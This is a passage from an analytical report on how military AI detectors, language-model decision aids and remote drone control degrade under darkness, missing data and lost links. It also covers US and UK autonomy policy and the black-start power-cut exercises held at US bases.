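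### Darkness, new scenes and unfamiliar angles

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors on drone images from civilian search and rescue, under nine simulated conditions, including smoke, dust, rain and darkness, each at three strengths. Each detector's threshold was set on clear images and kept fixed, since a crew can't retune it mid-mission. In clear images the detectors found between 74.5% and 89.1% of the people. When the simulated light fell to 4.5% of the original, none of them found anyone. A lower threshold would not have helped, because a score that covers all thresholds also fell almost to zero.

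Vinaykumar and Kamasani are high-school students and their paper is a preprint, but they have published their code and results, so others can repeat the test. They also ran one detector on 300 real night images, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. The images show cities, so the change of scene may explain part of the failure.

The same damage can have very different effects on images from different cameras. Heavy simulated rain lowered one detector's recall by less than 4 percentage points on one set of images, but from 76.9% to 5.6% on another. The rain streaks were larger in larger images, while the people stayed about the same size in pixels.

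Averages can hide such collapses, as *AVID* (2026) points out. In *REOBench* (2025), the score of a model for overhead imagery fell only 5.5 points on average, from 62.3 to 56.8, across twelve kinds of image damage. A commander who saw only an average like that would not know whether the model fails under one particular condition.

A model can also score well by using the background of an image instead of the object. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. It named 99.1% of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the vehicles in both the training and the test images, leaving only a thin frame of ground. The network still named 73.3% correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

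That clue disappears when the vehicle moves. On a larger set of civilian vehicles, accuracy was 96.8% in familiar scenes and 22.8% in new ones. Accuracy in new scenes rose to 30.8% when the images showed only the vehicle, so the background had been causing some of the errors.

Accuracy also depended on the radar's viewing angle. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Having training images from the tested angle for only some vehicles could make the network worse at recognising the others. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy was 22.4% when the network lacked such images for every vehicle. When it lacked them for only a few, it identified 9.0% of those and mostly mistook them for vehicles it had seen from that angle. An army that updates its image library for most enemy vehicles but not all may therefore get worse at recognising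 the rest.

Tests on aerial military imagery are rarer. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran publicly available detectors on 3,316 unpublished frames showing people, tanks, other military vehicles and cars. The best reached an average precision of almost 30%, even though the test counted tanks and cars as one class. Further training on civilian drone images improved results on aerial images but worsened them on images taken from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need military training images. Their results don't apply directly to a model such as Ukraine's, which has millions of frames from the war.

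These tests show that Holland Michel is only partly right that such failures are impossible to anticipate. Nobody can predict which frame a model will get wrong, but a tester can learn in advance that a detector fails at dusk, and a commander can forbid its use then. Failures in untested conditions remain unpredictable.

### Language models given incomplete or contradictory reports

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names disguised. Each model had to propose a course of action. Three language models then graded each proposal from 0 to 1 against a checklist covering the choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops.

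The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.82 when the researchers deleted 20% of it, 0.74 when they deleted 40%, and 0.52 when they deleted 60%. Replacing 40% of the information with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources lowered the score to 0.48, a larger drop than deleting the same share caused.

Some of this decline is unavoidable, because nobody can pick the right targets from a report that no longer mentions them. Li and colleagues didn't give the damaged scenarios to human officers, so the scores don't show how much of the decline is due to the models rather than the damaged data. More worryingly, their reading of the answers was that the models generally didn't become cautious or ask for more information. When a scenario left out the terrain and nearby civilians but kept troop numbers, the models often just compared the numbers. When reports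 contradicted each other, they tended to pick one and ignore the other.

The grading has weaknesses, since the checklist gives no points for asking a question and the three graders were also among the nine models tested. But Li and colleagues found that the grades correlated strongly with human experts' judgments on a sample of 27 scenarios.

The fault may also lie in the documents a language model receives. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) describes a system that retrieves passages from a manual and gives them to a language model. Three Brazilian Air Force pilots rated its answers. On a question about the weaknesses of one formation, every pilot gave every model 3 out of 5, which suggests the retrieved passages were at fault. Three pilots are too few for statistical conclusions, but swapping the model while keeping the documents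 the same is an easy way to locate a fault.

### Defences and their limits

Out-of-distribution detection compares each new input with the training data and flags those that look unusual. It could flag the truck at dusk as unlike anything in the training data. However, the software has to measure the relevant differences, and even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. At 30 frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary frames would raise 90 false alarms a minute. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend putting a light sensor on the aircraft, which is a simpler way to detect darkness.

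Cross-checking looks for disagreement between sensors. Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, built a drone detector in which each camera's output divides a total of 1 among belief that a drone is present, belief that it isn't, and uncertainty. Suppose one camera gives 0.8 to "drone" and the other gives 0.8 to "no drone", each with an uncertainty of 0.2. Simple averaging leaves the uncertainty at 0.2, although the cameras contradict each other. The researchers' method first turns the conflict into uncertainty, which in its simplest setting raises the figure to about 0.71.

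Combining the thermal and visible-light cameras raised accuracy to 0.670, from 0.604 for thermal alone and 0.598 for visible light alone. The step for handling conflicts between the cameras made no measurable difference, because they almost never contradicted each other in the test videos. Cross-checking also cannot help when both cameras miss the same drone, because there is no disagreement to detect.

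Training with inputs removed worked well for Zhao and colleagues. *Admoab-DETR* (2026) reports the best balance at a removal probability of 0.6, while much higher values gave the model too little training in combining input from both cameras. This kind of training prepares a model only for the faults its developers chose. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors on mild and moderate simulated darkness. In the strongest simulated darkness, recall rose from zero to between 6% and 19%. On the real night images, the retrained detector found 4 of the 759 people, up from 2. One detector also became noticeably worse in 17 of 24 other conditions.

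A system abstains when it gives no answer because it is too uncertain. This is useful only if the system tends to be more uncertain when it is wrong. The drone detector assigned higher uncertainty to a wrongly located drone than to a correctly located one in about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. With a separate measure of how precisely the model could place the box around the drone, the figure was 74%.

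How the system reports an abstention matters as much as when it abstains. When this detector is too uncertain, it reports that no drone is present. An air defence crew would see the same screen whether the sky was clear or the cameras had failed, and a crew used to relying on the software would have little reason to check. A separate "cannot tell" message would alert the crew to such a failure so that they could act on it.

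### Smaller models on board

A headquarters that loses its link to a data centre may fall back on a smaller model running locally. Li and colleagues ran three small language models on a gaming laptop. With complete information, they scored between 0.17 and 0.22, while the best remote model scored 0.84. The small models' proposals complied with the laws of war in 31% to 38.5% of the cases that tested this, compared with 92% for the best remote model.

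Compressing a model saves memory and time but lowers quality further. When the researchers stored the numbers in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, with 4 bits each instead of 16, the average time per decision fell from 28.5 to 18.4 seconds. Its score fell from 0.22 to 0.12, and its legal compliance from 35% to 12%.

The laptop's graphics processor is rated at about 150 watts. If it ran at that level throughout, each decision would use about 1.2 watt-hours before compression and 0.8 after, but Li and colleagues didn't measure actual consumption. The small models were general-purpose, so a model trained for a narrow military task might do better.

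Liezenga and colleagues found the same trend in image detectors, where models with more parameters generally performed better. However, they used parameter counts as a rough guide to speed and didn't measure power.

The switch to a smaller local model can itself be a failure that goes unnoticed, because the recommendations keep arriving in the same format. Unless the screen names the model that produced them, staff may trust them as much as they trusted the larger model's recommendations.

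### What a laboratory leaves out

Testers choose their conditions in advance, whereas an enemy can look for the conditions in which a detector does worst and change tactics when the developers fix that weakness. Enemies also adapt their decoys and camouflage to what works, so a fixed set of test images soon becomes outdated. Liezenga and colleagues used footage of real military vehicles, but it came from a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway.

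Faults in the field also occur together. Vinaykumar and Kamasani applied one condition at a time, but a drone on a winter night may face darkness, snow and a jammed data link at once. The combined loss may be larger than one would expect from the separate results.

The scores also don't measure how often a fault will occur. Zhao and colleagues chose the number of images to remove themselves. Fan and colleagues did better by taking the range of delays from the logs of a vehicle on a busy road. An armed force would need similar logs from drones under jamming, including drones that were lost.

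The three Brazilian pilots were the only people who used these systems during the tests. A good crew might notice that a detector has found nothing for an hour and switch to another camera, or it might assume there is nothing to find.

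## Human control when operators lose contact, information or time

Suppose an officer has approved an attack on a truck and a drone is on its way. The officer keeps control by understanding what the drone is heading for, changing the attack if the truck moves, and stopping it if the truck turns out to be an ambulance. Understanding, approving, changing and stopping an attack each depend on the network in a different way, so one failure can remove some of these abilities and leave the others.

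### What each part of control needs

Understanding requires the most inputs. The officer needs live video, the drone's true position, current records of nearby buildings, and clocks that agree closely enough for the software to match the video with other reports. The screen also has to show the system's condition, such as how old the picture is and which model labelled it. The US Department of Defense's policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for displays that give trained operators transparent feedback on the system's status and make clear which actions it will take by itself. A frozen image with no timestamp would not meet that requirement, although it might look fine.

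To approve a strike, an officer needs enough time to decide and a way to send the decision. US forces struck 1,000 or more targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. One officer approving them all would have had less than a minute and a half for each target, and ten officers working round the clock would have had about 14 minutes. The published total doesn't include the number of officers, so we can't tell from it how much thought each strike received. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that AI tools can turn processes of hours or days into seconds, in a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. He added that humans will always make the final decision, but they can still have too little time to make it well.

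To change an attack, the officer must receive a current picture and send a command, so delay in either direction matters. Stopping it requires the least data. A stop command can fit in a few dozen bytes, while live video takes millions of bits a second, so a weak link may still carry the command after the video has frozen. The officer can then stop the attack but can't see whether to do so. If the video works but the command link is dead, the officer can watch the drone approach the ambulance but can't intervene. If both links work but the coordinates are false, the officer has the authority and means to intervene but sees no reason to.

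Designers can choose what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. Most weapons carry on until they receive a stop command, so the operator cannot stop them once the link is lost. A drone could instead carry on only while it keeps receiving permission, like a train that brakes when the driver lets go of the handle. Losing the link would then end the attack, but an enemy could also end it by jamming the link.

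### Delayed pictures and late handovers

Delays of a few hundred milliseconds impair an operator's control even when the link still works. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, MacKenzie and Ware (1993) had people point at targets on a screen with a mouse. When the cursor lagged by 225 milliseconds, movements took 64% longer and errors rose by 214%. In *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?*, Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019) tested 28 people in a simulator and found that remote driving began to worsen at a delay of about 300 milliseconds. Varying the delay from moment to moment didn't consistently make driving worse.

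Longer delays change how people work. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, gave operators a mechanical arm that responded up to about three seconds late. The operators stopped steering continuously and instead made a small movement, waited to see the result, and then made another. This is slow but safe when an arm is picking up a block, but a pilot landing an aircraft can't stop and wait. For this reason, the US Air Force had a crew at the airfield handle takeoff and landing for its Predator and Reaper drones over a direct radio link. A second crew, often in the United States, flew the rest of the mission by satellite.

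The longer a dropout lasts, the more out of date the picture becomes. A truck travelling at 50 km/h moves about 14 metres a second, so after five seconds it may be 70 metres from where the screen shows it. The experiments with steady delays probably understate this problem, because their participants could learn the delay and allow for it. In a dropout, the operator must first notice that the picture has stopped, which is hard when the scene shows a parked vehicle.

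Automation can keep a system operating when the communications link drops, but a person has to take over when the automation reaches its limits. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or about 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, and the slowest driver took almost 26 seconds. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds' warning acted sooner but generally made worse decisions.

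The driving times are probably too short for a drone operator who has been watching another aircraft. A car driver already has the road in view, while the operator has to work out where the new aircraft is, what it was doing and why it needs help.

The kind of work the automation does also affects the handover. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and found that more automation improved results while it worked and worsened them when it failed. Worse results after a failure became much more likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Targeting software makes the same change when it goes from drawing a box around a truck to recommending which gun should fire at it.

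Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an opinion article, argues that armed forces should train with degraded communications and preserve skills such as navigating and communicating without a computer. It also claims that skilled people are more likely to notice when equipment starts to fail silently. This is plausible for navigation, where a sailor can compare a GPS position with the coastline, but less so for a targeting picture fused from 179 data sources, which nobody could reproduce by hand in the time available.

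### Trusting the advice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges to watch. Some students also had a computer aid that usually told them when something needed a response. When the aid missed an event that was visible on the gauges, students with the aid caught it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right.

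*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent experiment on decisions to kill, in which more than 500 people identified targets in a simulated drone mission as enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, which made them substantially less accurate. Because the robot's advice carried no information, the experiment resembles a case in which an officer receives false data through software that presents it as certain.

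The participants were untrained students and members of the public, and no real lives were at stake. Military training may help, but investigations of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns suggest that trained crews can over-rely on automation too. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some of them with advice from an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of the advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The study compared different people, so it doesn't show that a short training course would cause over-reliance, but a commander who runs one should probably test for it.

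### One person, many vehicles

An operator's capacity depends on how long each vehicle can look after itself. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure of this, which in its simplest form is

number of vehicles = (time alone ÷ time needed per visit) + 1.

If a drone can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can run ten drones. If interference cuts the nine minutes to two, the same person can run only three. This calculation assumes that the drones need attention at different times. A jammer may affect all ten at once, and if they all need attention together, the last one waits nine minutes. The operator is then overloaded, even though every radio may be working again.

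In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had people redirect simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Participants could manage up to 12 missiles but did worse with 16. These missiles flew themselves and needed only occasional decisions. Operators who must also fly the vehicles and search for targets reach their limit with fewer of them. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated drones while looking for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. Automatic alarms and an autopilot each reduced the conflict between these tasks.

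Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed 20 studies in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* and estimated that an alarm or diagnostic aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. An aid that is right 95% of the time in clear weather could fall below 70% in smoke, and a busy operator might keep using it.

In the largest demonstration, one person commanded about 100 ground and air robots at a US military training site. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, report that the commander completed the missions, although the estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold. This shows that a practised member of the team that built the system can do the job, but not that the commander could have examined 100 decisions to use force, because sending robots to search a building is a different task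 from judging who is inside.

### What a drone does when the link breaks

Designers have to decide in advance what the drone will do when it can't receive commands. The main choices are:

| Response to a lost link | What the drone needs | Effect on the mission | What people still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Position, power and a safe route | Ends the mission | They can launch again |
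| Circle and wait | Position and spare fuel | Delays the mission | Everything, if the link comes back in time |
| Land or self-destruct | A safe place, or a reliable destruct device | Ends the mission and may lose the drone | Nothing, but the drone attacks nobody |
| Continue to an approved target | Onboard tracking | May complete the mission | The choice of target, but no power to cancel |
| Select a target by itself | Onboard recognition, and usually position | May complete the mission | Only the limits set before launch |

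A drone that loses its link may be unable to return to base safely, because the jammer that cut the link may also have blocked satellite navigation. The software that handles a lost link can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link during a test flight in Maryland, failed to follow its programmed procedure because of a software fault, and flew into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control. Another aircraft can sometimes intervene when the operator cannot, if it is close enough. In September 2009 a crew lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan, and a US fighter fired on it as it headed towards Tajikistan.

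Circling leaves the most options available but uses the most fuel. It also leaves the drone exposed, so it suits a Reaper at high altitude better than a small battery-powered drone over a trench. Landing may let the enemy capture a working drone, and a self-destruct charge adds a hazard for the soldiers who handle it.

Whether a drone is continuing to a target or selecting one depends on what its operator chose. Under the Department of Defense definitions, an operator can select a single vehicle or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank doesn't count as a group. A drone that continues towards the formation its operator picked is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that looks for any tank of a given model is autonomous, even if both run the same software.

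Homing weapons that find their target after launch are hard to classify as autonomous or semi-autonomous. The Pentagon treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the only targets in the seeker's view will be the ones the operator selected. Those procedures work only if the information used at launch is still correct when the seeker starts searching. If the selected tanks have driven away and tractors have arrived, the seeker's view will contain vehicles that the operator didn't select.

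Weapons that choose their own targets already exist. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, patrols an area and dives on enemy radars. A UN panel of experts on Libya reported in 2021 that the Turkish Kargu-2 was programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator. The panel didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had attacked anyone in that mode.

### What the US and British rules require

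The most explicit US rule on a lost link is no longer in force. It appeared in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the system "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorised human operator had not already selected. A drone that lost contact could still continue to a target its operator had approved.

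The 2023 version omits that sentence but still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone designed to start choosing targets when its link breaks would therefore count as an autonomous weapon. Unless an exemption applied, three senior officials would have to approve it before development and again before fielding. The deletion therefore changes less in practice than it might seem to, but testers no longer have an explicit statement about communications failure to test against.

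A broader, partly overlapping rule requires weapons to complete an attack within a time, an area and other limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If a weapon can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A drone that can't meet these limits and has no link must terminate the engagement, because it can't obtain input. But losing the link doesn't by itself trigger this requirement, so a drone that can still reach its approved target on time and inside the permitted area may continue.

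The 2023 text also widened an exemption for defensive weapons. Certain autonomous weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks can skip the senior review if an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment, not people. In 2012 this covered the "static defense" of staffed bases and "onboard defense" of crewed platforms. It now also covers networked defence, in which the weapon may be away from the base it protects. An operator-supervised weapon is defined as one whose operator can step in and end an attack before unacceptable damage occurs. A remote operator can do this only while the network link works, so a weapon that keeps firing after the link fails is effectively unsupervised.

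The directive's definition of failure lists communications degradation, jamming and spoofing among the causes. Human Rights Watch is a campaigning organisation critical of autonomous weapons, and its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites this list as official recognition of their risks. Under the definition, minimising failure means keeping unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not avoiding all risk by never attacking. The definition doesn't specify what level is acceptable.

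The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it appears to leave out much of the software that headquarters use to find and recommend targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would help with the failures described here, since a false coordinate usually enters the chain long before it reaches the weapon.

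On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gives early September as the deadline. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum orders faster adoption of AI and reverses several of the previous administration's oversight requirements. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to ask the defence secretary how he would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or restricted operators' judgment over the use of force. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early October, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

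The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them, and says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, though the panel's approval doesn't make them law.

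If people only monitored actions that AI had started, a failed link would let an attack go ahead instead of preventing it.

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence said that any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". It said this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system's operation beforehand. Unlike the 2012 US directive, the paper has no specific requirement for a lost link. A British drone that lost contact could continue within its limits if officials judged them sufficient for the setting.

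### Onboard autonomy as a fallback

Supporters of onboard autonomy say that the important human decision comes before launch. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the phrase human "in the loop" implies constant oversight that even existing conventional weapons don't have, since nobody can recall an artillery shell once it is fired. It adds that US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which makes autonomous weapons more important. On this view, a drone that finishes its approach after losing its link, even to jamming, is carrying out a decision that a person has already made.

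In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it called for limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and for supervision by people who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time. Critics object that the facts can change after a commander approves an attack. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which Britain has ratified and the United States has not, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. A commander who has lost contact with the weapon may learn this but be unable to stop the attack.

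How much these arguments matter depends on the time between approval and strike. Suppose that civilians come into the danger area at random, on average once every 30 minutes. The chance that at least one arrival happens within t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/30).

| | Time from approval to strike | Chance that a civilian arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone covering its last 500 metres at 90 km/h | 20 seconds | 1% |
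| Small drone flying 10 km at 100 km/h | 6 minutes | 18% |
| Cruise missile flying 1,000 km at 880 km/h | 68 minutes | 90% |
| Drone searching an area for two hours | up to 2 hours | up to 98% |

Even a working link can't prevent all of these cases. Suppose the operator needs six seconds to notice and decide, and the command to cancel takes two more to get through. In the 20-second approach, the operator could then cancel in time only for someone who arrives in the first 12 seconds. Losing the link would remove a chance to save someone in about 7 of every 1,000 strikes with that approach, and in nearly 180 of every 1,000 with the six-minute flight.

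The supporters' case is therefore strong for the last seconds of an attack in an empty area but weak for a long search. But the 30-minute figure is only an assumption, and a short gap doesn't make an attack safe in a town. On a street where someone passes every minute on average, there is a 28% chance that someone will arrive during the 20-second approach.

The comparison with a shell also has limits. A shell lands at or near the place its crew chose, but a homing drone can switch its aim to something else, and the laboratory tests of image detectors show that a model may perform poorly in darkness or unfamiliar scenes. A fair comparison also has to include what the commander would otherwise use. If the alternative to a drone with onboard guidance is a barrage of unguided shells, the drone may harm fewer people even though nobody can call it back.

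The calculation also assumes that the officer identified the truck correctly. The picture improves as a drone approaches. A vehicle that is 20 pixels wide at 2 kilometres is 80 pixels wide at 500 metres, and a red cross on its side may become visible only then. An operator is most likely to discover a mistake in the last seconds of the approach, when a low-flying drone is also most likely to lose its signal behind trees or buildings.

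Faster planning could strengthen or weaken human control. The US process for planning air strikes starts 72 hours ahead, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who think AI tools could greatly shorten it. A shorter process would leave less time for a target to change between selection and strike. But if the time saved came from the minutes an officer spends examining the target, the officer would understand less and be more likely to approve the wrong target.

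Limits on time and area can replace some of the lost control, as both the US directive and the ICRC propose. A drone needs only a clock to obey a time limit, and an ordinary quartz clock drifts by a second or two a day, but to stay inside an area the drone needs to know its position. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, its position becomes less certain with every minute of flight, and if the signal is false, the drone may cross the boundary while its software shows it inside. An approval that expires after a few minutes is therefore a more dependable safeguard than a geographic boundary.

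## Planned power cuts and drone trials

The US armed forces regularly cut the power to whole bases to find out what stops working. In 2025, the satellite link to the US Navy's drone boats failed during a test, unintentionally revealing the boats' dependence on it. Such trials can expose dependencies that modellers did not know to include in their models.

### How a base power cut works

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US Department of Defense, developed the method and has used it since 2018. Its engineers have taken 33 bases off the public grid, for up to 15 hours at a time, according to MIT News' *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases*. The bases had more than 800,000 people between them. Robert McMahon, then a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in October 2019 that each exercise cost between $250,000 and $500,000 (Air & Space Forces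 Magazine, 2019).

Planning takes months. Engineers visit the base several times to study each building and the missions inside it, and they prepare for anything that could endanger people's health. On the day, technicians disconnect the base from the grid before anyone starts a generator. Batteries should then keep computers and network equipment running until the generators take over. The base's own staff must handle any failures.

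Observers watch from sites across the base. In Army exercises, some are soldiers who specialise in generators, while others look at the effect on missions (Gest, 2025, *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness*). Lincoln Laboratory's final report gives the time of each important event in each building. Engineers can use those times to tell whether a headquarters lost its phones because its own battery failed or because a communications room elsewhere had gone down a minute earlier.

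Congress made the exercises compulsory in 2021, under the name "black start exercise". Section 2920 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the departments of the Army, the Navy and the Air Force to each hold at least five a year through fiscal year 2032, none longer than five days. Each exercise must show whether the backup systems start on their own, take over the load and carry it until outside power returns. It must also identify dependencies between the base's infrastructure systems. At the 2019 prices, the minimum of 15 exercises a year would cost between $3.75 million and $7.5 million.

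The Air Force was writing energy plans for 70 major installations in 2019. At five exercises a year, it would need 14 years to reach them all. Its goal for fiscal 2025 was ten exercises, according to Hites in *Exercise improves JBER's ability to deal with power loss*.

The same law requires that, by the end of fiscal 2030, energy for every base's critical missions be available at least 99.9% of the time, which allows almost nine hours a year without power. For the most critical missions, the Pentagon can require up to 99.9999%, which allows about 32 seconds a year.

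### Faults that routine tests had missed

Early on 19 November 2020, the power went off across Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. Stapleton (2020), in *JB McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst Pulls the Plug*, reports that generators started at some buildings but not at others. Over more than 12 hours, staff found that emergency circuits, batteries and generators did not always support the mission as intended. They also found dependencies between buildings that they had overlooked, for instance in the communications network.

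The base's technicians had been testing the generators regularly, one building at a time. Such tests hide dependencies between buildings because the rest of the base still has power. Suppose a headquarters has a good generator but its phones run through equipment in a hut half a mile away. The phones will work when technicians cut power only to the headquarters, but they will fail in a base-wide outage because the hut loses power too.

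At some bases the monthly test was even weaker. According to Gest, staff ran the engine for a few minutes without disconnecting the building from the grid, so they learned that the engine started but not what it powered. Pentagon policy also calls for a yearly full-load test with the grid supply completely disconnected, according to *Black Start Exercise* (Haye, Warner and Landis, 2024), a briefing on the exercise at Fort Moore, an Army base in Georgia. Either some bases had skipped that test, or passing it for each building had not been enough.

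Different faults appear as a power cut goes on. In the first seconds, an old battery may fail, and the equipment it protects shuts down abruptly. Lincoln Laboratory's Christopher Lashway described a large communications room losing power this way, which took down the base's phones and computers. Next, the generator may start but supply only part of a building that its occupants thought was fully covered. Later, the computer rooms overheat because emergency circuits often don't power the air conditioning. After several hours, generators run out of fuel if nobody has arranged to refill them.

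A short test would catch the first of these faults but probably not the last two. The cooling fault could matter a good deal for AI because a room full of processors gives off a lot of heat. Marine Corps Gazette (2022) says future bases may host the computing power that AI runs on.

Fort Moore's planners ran two smaller power cuts before the main one. Their list of faults includes worn-out batteries in network switches, gaps in the refuelling plan, and critical buildings missing from the official list. They also listed trouble with network towers, a category in which they included both mobile phones and backup radios. If the phones and radios both failed because the same towers lost power, that was a common-cause failure, and a plan that counted the radios as a separate fallback was wrong.

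In another exercise, a fire-suppression system filled a hangar with foam because the pressure dropped just as a switch reset. This is the kind of unplanned interaction Perrow had in mind. A modeller mapping the hangar's dependencies would have no reason to connect the two events.

Some dependencies involved soldiers' families. Pentagon guidance restricts the use of generators at daycare centres, so a power cut can close a centre and send a soldier home to look after a child. Martha Kiene, who runs the Army's power reliability programme, told Gest that these absences seriously affect missions. This is a logical dependency in Rinaldi's classification.

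| Base | Date | Length of the power cut | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst, New Jersey | November 2020 | More than 12 hours | Some generating equipment did not start; staff found unrecorded dependencies in communications |
| Miramar, California | February 2021 | Two cuts of 6 hours | The base ran on its own power and aircraft kept flying |
| Fort Carson, Colorado | April 2023 | About 10 hours 25 minutes | Most non-critical buildings had power again within minutes or hours, but a few circuits caused trouble |
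| Fort Moore, Georgia | 2024 | Up to 8 hours, as planned | Weak batteries in network switches, trouble with phones and backup radios |
| Elmendorf-Richardson, Alaska | June 2025 | Not published | The stands that fill fuel trucks lost power, and crews found another way to fill them |

Miramar is the clearest success. Its microgrid, a local power system that can separate from the public grid, draws on diesel, natural gas, solar power and landfill gas. The base tested it while the aircraft wing was still flying.

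On a large base, some failures are almost certain. Fort Carson's exercise covered 93 critical facilities, according to Switzer (2023), in *Black Start tests Fort Carson resiliency*. If each relied on one generator with a 99% chance of starting, and the generators failed independently, the chance that all 93 would start is

0.99⁹³ = 39%.

With a 95% chance each, it falls below 1%. A commander therefore needs to decide beforehand which buildings get the spare generators. The published accounts don't give the real failure rate, and failures may not be independent, because batteries bought together wear out at about the same time.

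People also worked around failures during the exercises, a response the cascade models omit. At Fort Carson, emergency staff kept working with a limited computer network and battery-powered handheld radios. In Alaska, crews filled their trucks using a vehicle designed for the airfield's fuel hydrants, and the fuel team roughly doubled its usual daily output. At RAF Lakenheath in England, a munitions controller logged operations by hand, according to the 48th Fighter Wing. These were all slow physical tasks or simple record-keeping, which are much easier to do by hand than a targeting cell's work.

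### What the exercises leave out

Fort Moore's planners told residents that an outage would come within a certain window, and had the few people who knew the exact time sign non-disclosure agreements. They admitted that the time became harder to keep secret as the date approached. The outage would not have been a surprise even if the secret had held, because the planners had been working with the base's units for months. Lashway counts this as a benefit, since staff can fix problems before the power goes off. The outage then exposes only the problems that preparation missed, so an unexpected cut would probably cause more failures.

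The planners would also have called off the exercise during severe weather, a real emergency or an unplanned outage. That is sensible, but storms are a common cause of long outages, and they block roads and keep repair crews at home.

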